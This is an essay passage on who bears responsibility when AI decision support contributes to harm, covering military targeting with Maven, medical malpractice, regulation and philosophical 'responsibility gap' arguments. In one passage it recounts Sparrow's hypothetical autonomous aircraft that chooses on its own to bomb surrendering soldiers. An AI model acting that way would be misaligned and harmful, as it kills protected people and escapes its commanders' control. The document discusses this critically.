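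The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and the general submitted findings to Central Command in April. In May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Months later Central Command had still not released the findings.

Sources gave CNN two explanations for the delay. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official also said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. A source critical of the Pentagon said it was "in damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later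 lost his job.

The official's explanation would justify a long investigation, but not withholding its lessons from people who are still choosing targets. Cohen's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, although the information could help commanders avoid another mistake. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, which the Pentagon can give whether or not anyone committed a crime.

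### Rules on human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not clearly cover planning software like Maven, which recommends a target and leaves a person to order the strike.

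Even if the directive covered Maven, a strike like the one at Minab could comply with it. A commander approved the target, and the directive doesn't specify how long a commander must spend reviewing a target or how recent the evidence must be. A rule that addressed this error would require an image newer than a certain date, or a named officer's written reason for going ahead without one.

The Pentagon also has few people to develop and oversee such rules. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began.

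### Central Command's later changes

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners also use more public information about civilian activity and have stronger procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike.

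These changes address the right problem, because public listings and recent images can contradict the old record. False alarms should be tolerable too, because an analyst could check each flag against a new photograph. If 34 of 1,000 entries were wrong and the software had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would flag about 31 of the wrong entries and 97 correct ones, so only about one flag in four would be right. The other three wrong entries would go unflagged, and reviewers might examine them less carefully as a result.

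Nobody has published a test of the new version, so its real error rates are unknown. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database, so an error it finds for one strike may still be there when someone plans the next. If commanders did bypass the earlier warnings to save time, they could bypass these too, unless the software blocks a strike until someone has dealt with the flag.

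## Who pays when a doctor follows or overrides AI

Courts judge a doctor, much as lawyers judge a commander, by what she could reasonably have known and done at the time. In most countries, a patient who wants compensation has to prove negligence, which means showing four things:

1. The doctor owed the patient a duty of care. This is seldom in dispute once treatment has begun.
2. She breached it by falling below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same circumstances.
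3. The patient suffered harm.
4. The breach probably caused that harm.

A bad outcome alone doesn't make a doctor liable. Even a doctor who carelessly ignores a correct sepsis alert owes no compensation if the patient would probably have died anyway. Lawyers establish the standard of care by calling expert witnesses to describe what competent doctors usually do. This is harder with AI because doctors don't yet agree on its use. Sánchez points out that using AI is not customary enough for a doctor to be negligent merely for working without it.

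### Eight combinations

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when a doctor who uses AI would be liable under US law. The answer depends on whether the AI recommends standard treatment, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 100 mg, and the software recommends either that or 200 mg:

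| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Patient harmed? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| 100 mg | Yes | Overrides | Yes | Yes |
| 100 mg | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| 100 mg | No | Overrides | No | No |
| 200 mg | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| 200 mg | Yes | Overrides | Yes | No |
| 200 mg | No | Follows | Yes | Yes |
| 200 mg | No | Overrides | No | No |

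The patient is harmed in four of the eight cases, but the doctor is liable only in the two where she departed from the standard dose. A doctor who always gives the standard 100 mg avoids liability whatever the software recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues concluded the legally safest way to use AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions doctors would have made anyway. The law therefore discourages doctors from using AI on the patients it could help most, those for whom the standard treatment is wrong.

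This could change if AI becomes part of the standard of care, which the three lawyers expected to happen eventually, according to MedTech Dive. If competent doctors routinely followed a well-tested dosing system, a doctor who overrode a correct recommendation of 200 mg might be liable, and one who followed a wrong recommendation might not. Courts may also give less weight to custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many US courts, approved one that gives courts more room to ask whether a customary practice is reasonable.

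The table is easiest to apply to treatments with an accepted standard, such as the usual dose of a drug. Reading a scan has no equivalent, so the dispute is usually about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality. A jury may find it easier to believe that one would have if software detected it.

### What mock jurors decide

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) was an early test of how the public judges these cases. It gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently if she had accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient if she had rejected it. This partly contradicts the table, in which a doctor who sticks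 to standard care is always safe from liability.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University studied radiologists in a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 people to judge two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over missed lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the participants received different information about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

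| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. The AI hurt the radiologist's defence far more when it was right than it helped when it was wrong. Some participants in the disagreement group also learned the AI's error rates, which Bernstein says made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI.

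A lawyer's choice of error rate can also mislead jurors. The table's third row gives the false omission rate, the share of all-clear results that are wrong. It is low for almost any system when the condition is rare. Suppose 5% of scans show a bleed and the software raises no false alarms but misses half the bleeds. Only 2.6% of its all-clear results are wrong, which sounds excellent despite the missed bleeds. Jurors judging a radiologist who dismissed an alert need to know what share of alerts are correct.

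Jurors also see only the overrides that went badly. If radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had protected themselves from lawsuits by recalling every woman whose scan the software ranked in the top 1%, they could have caused up to 301 more false alarms among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such caution would subject patients to anxiety and extra tests.

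### One reading or two

The same researchers then tested whether a radiologist could reduce the penalty for disagreeing with AI. Their study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain bleed case again with 282 participants. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which makes bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, while seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

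The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he read it twice. The difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's group without AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame, although the two figures come from separate groups of people.

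A doctor who does two readings looks twice and can also form an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The second reading did not help the patient, so the experiment also shows how far a judgment of fault can depend on procedure. In a real clinic the extra reading might help, because a doctor who commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's answer is less likely to anchor on it, but it also takes time that hospitals often buy AI to save.

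### Why a real trial could go differently

These percentages describe individual opinions, not jury verdicts. If twelve participants were picked at random for a jury, at least seven would begin on the patient's side about 95% of the time after one reading and 47% after two. A change in individual opinion could therefore have a much larger effect on verdicts if the initial majority tends to win. Deliberation could also reverse it.

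The participants read a short summary and answered alone. They heard no expert testimony about what competent radiologists do, no cross-examination and no argument over whether the AI's error rates were admissible as evidence. More than half sided with the patient even when the case involved no AI, whereas US doctors win most malpractice trials. The experiments are therefore more reliable for showing that disagreeing with a correct AI hurts a doctor's defence than for estimating how often doctors would lose.

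Most malpractice claims also settle privately before trial. The AI penalty may have the most effect in these settlements, but a vignette can't test whether a hospital would pay to avoid a jury that might learn about an ignored alert. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 study, thinks hospitals could use such results when deciding whether to settle.

### A death after a normal report

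Price and colleagues found almost no case law on medical AI in 2019, and there is still very little. The nearest US precedent concerns software that applied fixed rules, so it is only a partial guide to systems that learn from data.

Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old in Alabama, went to a clinic for heart tests in August 2015 after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening program from HeartWise. According to FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, clinic staff ran the tests, HeartWise employees entered the data, and the software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later from an irregular heartbeat caused by a different congenital heart condition.

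HeartWise argued that its program was for screening, not diagnosis, and that doctors had full discretion over treatment. But the company had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Sampson's widow sued the company, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial, although the doctors had never asked it to dismiss the negligence claims against them. In May 2023 the Supreme Court of Alabama upheld part of that ruling and reversed the rest (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, 2023). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

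If other courts follow this reasoning, makers of decision support will have a strong defence, since nearly all of it leaves the decision to a person. Patients who sue them in the US face two further obstacles. A maker can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. And a maker of medical products can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, nevertheless told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI does.

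In England too, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about misuse of AI. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and give a better reason than that the system made it. Such a note would help an honest defence, but if the reason was poor, it would also help the patient's lawyer.

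### When software counts as a medical device

The US exemption for decision support that doctors can check comes from a 2016 law. The FDA does not regulate software as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
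- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads mammograms or brain scans fails the first condition, so it is a device even if its output is well explained. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on the exemption replaced a 2022 version and is more permissive in one respect. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For the fourth condition, the agency wants makers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it did in testing. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Clinician's Veto* that the guidance leaves autonomous software under FDA regulation.

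No current language model can meet the fourth condition if "the basis" means the calculation that produced the advice, because nobody can follow that calculation. Some systems can meet it if "the basis" means evidence that would justify the advice. For example, if a tool searches an approved set of guidelines and recommends a drug, a doctor can read the relevant passage, compare it with the patient's chart and decide for herself whether the drug is suitable, even if something else led the model to recommend it. The case is much weaker for a general chatbot that suggests a diagnosis from a page of notes, because its maker can't list what it drew on or test it on every question doctors might ask.

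The more lenient reading makes sense only if doctors do the review, and experiments have found that they often miss wrong advice even when the source is on the screen. But the law depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, not on how often they succeed, so a maker can qualify by designing for a review that few doctors have time to do.

The exemption also affects who pays. No regulator tests an exempt tool before sale, and the maker's instruction to review every recommendation can be used as evidence against a doctor who didn't. FDA review would not necessarily protect the maker from lawsuits. Since a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, the agency's strictest form of approval has blocked most state-law claims against the maker, but few AI devices have gone through it.

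### European rules on oversight and defects

The European Union's AI Act regulates human review more directly. It classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk and requires makers to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should be aware of the danger of automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

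These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that triage emergency patients, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A breach can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation.

Compensation comes from national negligence law and from the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove that it was defective and caused her injury, but not that its maker was careless. She also gets help with evidence that an opaque system would otherwise hide:

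- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

The maker can rebut all these presumptions. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong output is not automatically a defect. If a maker accurately discloses that its system misses 5% of cancers, a woman whose cancer it misses may have no claim. She would have a stronger claim if the system missed 30% of cancers in women like her and the maker had published only the average.

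The delay to the AI Act weakens the directive for now, because patients cannot establish a defect by showing a breach of oversight rules that don't yet apply. The directive does not make doctors liable without fault. Software already on the market stays under the older rules unless its maker modifies it substantially. The European Commission also proposed a law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

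### Contracts that move the cost

When a court awards a patient damages, a contract may decide who ultimately pays them. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes how agreements between vendors and hospitals shift liability before any case reaches court. The most important clauses are indemnities, which oblige one side to cover the other's losses, and caps, which limit how much one side can recover from the other.

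Suppose a patient wins $2 million and the court assigns half the fault to the vendor and half to the hospital. If the hospital has indemnified the vendor, the hospital pays the full $2 million. If the contract instead caps the vendor's liability at a year's fee of $200,000, a hospital that has paid the patient in full can recover only $200,000 from the vendor, not $1 million. Neither clause stops the patient from suing the vendor, because she never signed the contract. The EU directive also bars makers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, though companies can divide the cost among themselves.

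These clauses also affect safety. A vendor that never pays for errors has less reason to look for the patients its system fails. That gives the hospital more reason to look, but it may lack the data, the staff or any right to inspect the model. A hospital that agrees to indemnify the vendor is in effect insuring the product, so it should at least ask for error rates by patient group and notice of every update.

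### Where doctors, hospitals and makers want the risk to fall

In most US states, the health provider is currently liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own, for example if they install an AI system without reasonable checks.

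The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to change this. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, a framework it published in October divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and takes aim at vendors' indemnity clauses. In November the AMA adopted a policy that goes further. Bettelheim reports that it calls for:

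- federal and state laws protecting doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended;
- responsibility for hospitals, insurers and vendors when they require doctors to use a particular product and it causes harmful errors;
- a duty on AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The AMA's principle is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a risk and prevent it. This idea is familiar in the economics of law, and it often places liability on the developer. If doctors had to spend ten minutes on each of 100,000 recommendations to catch a fault, they would need almost 17,000 hours, while the developer might find and fix it in a few weeks. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis,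 where the doctor may have no way to verify the inputs.

The same principle sometimes places liability on the doctor, who can notice that a patient has no fever when the software reports one, while the developer cannot. Shielding doctors from liability for such errors would remove one reason for them to check. The shield's coverage would depend heavily on the words "as intended". If a tool's instructions require independent review, as the FDA exemption encourages, a doctor who simply followed its advice did not use it as intended, so the shield might not cover the cases for which doctors want it.

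Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform because, they argue, users struggle to find flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and avoid adding monitoring burdens that don't reflect a product's risk. The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. Each group's position closely follows its interests, but the case of Epic's sepsis alarm supports the hospitals' complaint, since the alarm's weaknesses came to light largely because a few academic hospitals had the means to test it.

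Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control and be accountable for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Hospitals worry about high-risk uses and about agents leaking patients' records.

### An insured AI prescriber in Utah

In a Utah pilot, the AI company carries some of the risk. The company, Doctronic, uses an AI agent to handle prescription renewals for chronic conditions, and LaRocco and colleagues report that the pilot covers 192 drugs. According to Anderson, Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance and Utah is considering shared liability. Anderson thinks more technology companies may accept part of the risk.

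Insurance gives an injured patient a source of compensation and gives the insurer a reason to demand evidence of reliability. Before expenses and profit, the premium has to cover

expected cost per renewal = chance of a successful claim × average payment

If one renewal in 100,000 leads to a $500,000 payment, the average cost is $5 per renewal. For new prescriptions of a dangerous drug, the chance might be one in 1,000, which would raise the average cost to $500. Renewals of low-risk drugs are therefore a natural place to start. But the insurer has little past data from which to estimate the chance, and software errors may not be independent. A doctor's lapse usually affects one patient, while a faulty update could affect thousands in a day and exhaust a policy priced for isolated mistakes.

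Most doctors are not ready to go even that far. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, and only 23.5% supported letting AI renew prescriptions for low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval for patients with no medical complications. Support for new prescriptions was 5% or less. When asked about a renewal or new prescription that had gone wrong, respondents put more responsibility on organisations than on individuals. They accepted more responsibility themselves if the AI had passed the case to a clinician who then agreed with it. The respondents were recruited through email lists and had an obvious interest in the answer, but their distinction is reasonable, because a clinician who never saw the case had no chance to prevent the error.

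A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The FDA has not yet cleared any autonomous prescribing service. Software that qualified as a prescriber would still have no money to pay a claim, so lawmakers would have to decide which person or company is liable for it.

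## The argument that no one can fairly be blamed

An insurer can compensate a dead patient's family without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that when an AI system contributes to a death, it may be that nobody does. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The argument runs as follows:

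1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. The maker of a learning system cannot foresee its particular outputs.
3. The user cannot check them.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So when such an output causes harm, nobody deserves blame.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that there is no one else to blame. This leaves out the hospital or army that chose the system, and several objections are based on that omission.

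### Learning machines and killer robots

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as instructed takes over responsibility. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

A learning system upsets this arrangement because nobody can specify its behaviour in full. The programmer of a neural network cannot inspect it to find out what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn. A system that keeps learning while people use it will unavoidably make some errors, because it learns by trial and error. It is easier to hold someone responsible for a system that stays fixed between updates, since its maker can test the same version that doctors will use. Matthias gives the example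 of software that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. If it tells a healthy patient that she has cancer, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, provided the system's limits were clear beforehand.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army of this risk, or if the system has learned to make choices they could not predict. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells may land off target. But Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the commander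 once the weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that moved us. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame.

The two philosophers draw different conclusions. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must adapt its morals and laws to them. Sparrow thinks armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the people it kills. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to a weapon that makes this the normal result.

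### When a person has the last word

Sparrow's aircraft chooses its own targets, whereas decision support leaves the choice to a person. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects faster combat to push people out of the decision. He also thinks a version of the problem remains when a human decides. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the software marks a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot makes the decision to fire but has no time to check the evidence for it.

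Matthias dismisses human checking in a footnote, saying that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. But a machine can be useful even when an expert controls it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the software reduced radiologists' workload even though they made every final decision.

A user can check an output only if she has other evidence and enough time to use it. A clinician in Nairobi who sees a red alert can examine the patient again, but Sparrow's pilot has only the display. It is harder to say whether the planners of the Minab strike could have checked, because the US inquiry remains unresolved. When a person made the decision, then, the argument that no one can fairly be blamed holds only if that person could not reasonably have known better. Even then, somebody else usually decided how much time and information she would have.

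### Blame for choosing the system

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a commander can deserve blame for knowingly sending an unpredictable system on a mission in which it kills civilians, and that a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. Matthias concedes something similar about a manufacturer that sells self-adjusting lifts without warning of their dangers, but he calls this a different point. He is right that blame for taking or hiding a risk differs from blame for a particular output, but blame for the risk may be what matters to a bereaved family.

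The same distinction weakens the claim about foresight. Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's dose recommendations is dangerously wrong, and a hospital receives 20,000 a year. A manager who knows the error rate can expect about 20 dangerous recommendations a year, even though nobody can say which patients they will affect. Matthias replies that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. But people blame a drunk driver for killing a pedestrian even though he could not have known whom he would hit.

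A better reply is that some known risks are worth taking. If doctors without the software would make 60 dangerous errors a year, a hospital that installs it after careful testing has done the right thing, and it is hard to blame anyone for the 20 that still occur. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare this with a bridge that collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that this occasionally happens and that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same about an AI system's failures if the failure rate is as low as technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible.

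Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they think the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, while people still disagree about what it involves for AI. They also object to letting engineers set the acceptable failure rate, because engineers may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree.

The objections leave a much smaller gap than Matthias described, limited to harms that occur even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Medicine already has such harms, for example when a patient has an unpredictable allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed drug. A more serious problem is that it is unclear what counts as reasonable care, so people can claim that their case belongs in this group when it doesn't.

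### Whether existing practices are enough

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's reasoning as two cases, neither of which leaves a gap. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible. If we can't, there is no suitable target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one.

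This reasoning removes the gap by rejecting the demand that someone should answer for what happened. Sparrow defends that demand on the good grounds that a victim's relatives are entitled to know why the person died and who was responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also treats responsibility partly as a duty to answer to the people a decision affects. But a hospital can often give relatives much of what they are owed by explaining what went wrong, even if nobody deserves blame, so the lack of an explanation is more troubling than the lack of someone to blame.

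In a later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard observes that people already adjust how they respond to someone who cannot understand blame or reply to it in the usual way, as parents do when they correct a toddler. *Find the Gap* (2024) supports his view that gaps in knowledge and control are routine among humans and do not remove responsibility. A surgeon who operates in an emergency with incomplete notes still has to answer for her decisions.

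*Find the Gap* also criticises Tigard for not explaining what justifies these practices. It suggests that holding people responsible is justified because it helps them become more responsible. This is a good reason to ask a doctor to account for a decision she only partly controlled, since she and her colleagues may decide better next time. It is a weaker reason to punish her, because a punishment that improves later decisions can still be unfair.

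### Many people who each did a little wrong

If no individual deserves much blame, perhaps the institution does. A hospital doesn't need feelings to make decisions, explain them, apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. Danaher reports that the philosopher Christian List would treat some AI systems like organisations, as agents with a form of responsibility of their own. That seems less promising for decision-support software, which lacks a hospital's money and authority.

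Institutions can also hide responsibility. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to find one whose contribution justifies serious blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. It is much older than AI. Suppose four people each have a chance to catch a dangerous fault in a hospital's software, and each check catches half the faults that reach it:

| Who checks | Faults that get through |
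|---|---|
| All four | 6% |
| Three of the four | 12.5% |
| Nobody | 100% |

If one person skips her check while the other three do theirs, the risk rises by only about six percentage points. If all four skip, it rises by 94 points, far more than the roughly 24 points that four separate lapses would add up to. Each can truthfully say that her lapse would have mattered little if the others had done their checks.

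That excuse has a limit, because once the other three had skipped their checks, hers would have caught half the faults. If she knew about the others, her lapse was serious. If she didn't, the person who ran the whole process should have known, because tracking whether the checks happened was part of that job. Some philosophers conclude that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. But a long list of people who are each slightly to blame may still not satisfy a family, and each person on it can blame the others.

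*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) goes further and describes action in automated therapy as something humans and machines produce jointly. This may be a good account of how a treatment comes about, but investigators still need to know which person could have acted differently.

In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) drew on observations of breast screening and cancer treatment planning meetings. They found that staff made their decisions understandable to each other and to the organisation as part of their ordinary work. Software that gives no usable explanation of its output could disrupt this long before anyone is harmed. An institution can therefore bear real responsibility, but only if its staff can reconstruct who decided what.

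### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They separate four gaps, illustrated here with invented examples:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | A patient dies after a wrong alert, although the maker, the hospital and the doctor all took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis that software suggested |
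| Public accountability | An official who can justify the decision to the public | A police force cannot explain a face match because the supplier keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Engineers improve average accuracy and assume that someone else will find out which patients get wrong answers |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund can pay a family without anyone giving them an explanation. Software that explains its outputs may help a doctor talk to her patient, but it does not make anyone test the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable software is not enough to close the gaps. They also argue that it is not always necessary, because a manager who knows that a system is opaque can still be responsible for using it safely.

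### Meaningful human control

Their remedy is meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. It applies to the software together with the people and rules around it, and it has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole arrangement responds to the reasons of the people who matter, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does, and is able to fulfil that role.

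A sepsis alarm would fail the tracking condition if it kept recommending antibiotics for a dying patient who had chosen comfort care only, and nobody could stop it. It would fail the tracing condition if no one person both knew its weaknesses and had a duty to the hospital's patients. This could happen if the maker's statistician knew the weaknesses but had no such duty, while the doctor had the duty but didn't know the weaknesses.

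Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian. The legal process treated the driver as the person in control because she could have braked. They add that Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and that Arizona's authorities had allowed this to attract technology companies. On the face of it, Uber and the authorities therefore share some of the blame, and both owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

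The tracing condition is the more useful of the two for decision support, because a hospital can check it before switching the software on. It is hard to decide how much knowledge and ability is enough, though, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci leave that largely to later work. A hospital might claim to meet the condition by sending its doctors on a course, but the Pakistani trial of altered ChatGPT advice suggests this would not be enough.

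### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal is to fill the gap by agreement. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do, even if that person had no other link to the harm.

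Having someone volunteer to take responsibility answers part of Sparrow's worry about treating commanders unfairly. It also gives victims someone to question. But a promise cannot make a person guilty of something she neither did nor could have prevented. If a general signs for 1,000 robots and one of them kills a civilian, he can owe an explanation, an apology and his resignation, but it would be odd to call him a murderer. The proposal works best as a way to assign accountability, and only if the person who signs can also restrict or stop the system. Otherwise signing has little effect on that person until something goes wrong, and it doesn't change how the robots are used.

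Danaher argues that people should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open when they face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may be able to save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. She can persuade herself that there was a right answer, pass the decision to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to a colleague burdens the colleague, whereas a machine does not suffer from having to choose. Danaher concludes that delegating such choices to machines can be worthwhile, although nobody then bears full responsibility for the result.

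He says that the claim holds only sometimes and that some systems make the burden worse. The claim has little bearing on most decision support. A false sepsis alert is an ordinary error, and nobody benefits from leaving it unexplained. Even in a tragic choice, somebody decides whether the software should favour younger patients or those most likely to survive, and others can ask that person to defend the rule.

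### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Philosophers who write about the gap worry that there will be no one to blame fairly. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an accident takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person typically had only limited control over the technology.

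One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps sending water to the reactor. They thought the reactor had too much water because the control room did not show the level directly and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Early headlines blamed human error.

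Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them.

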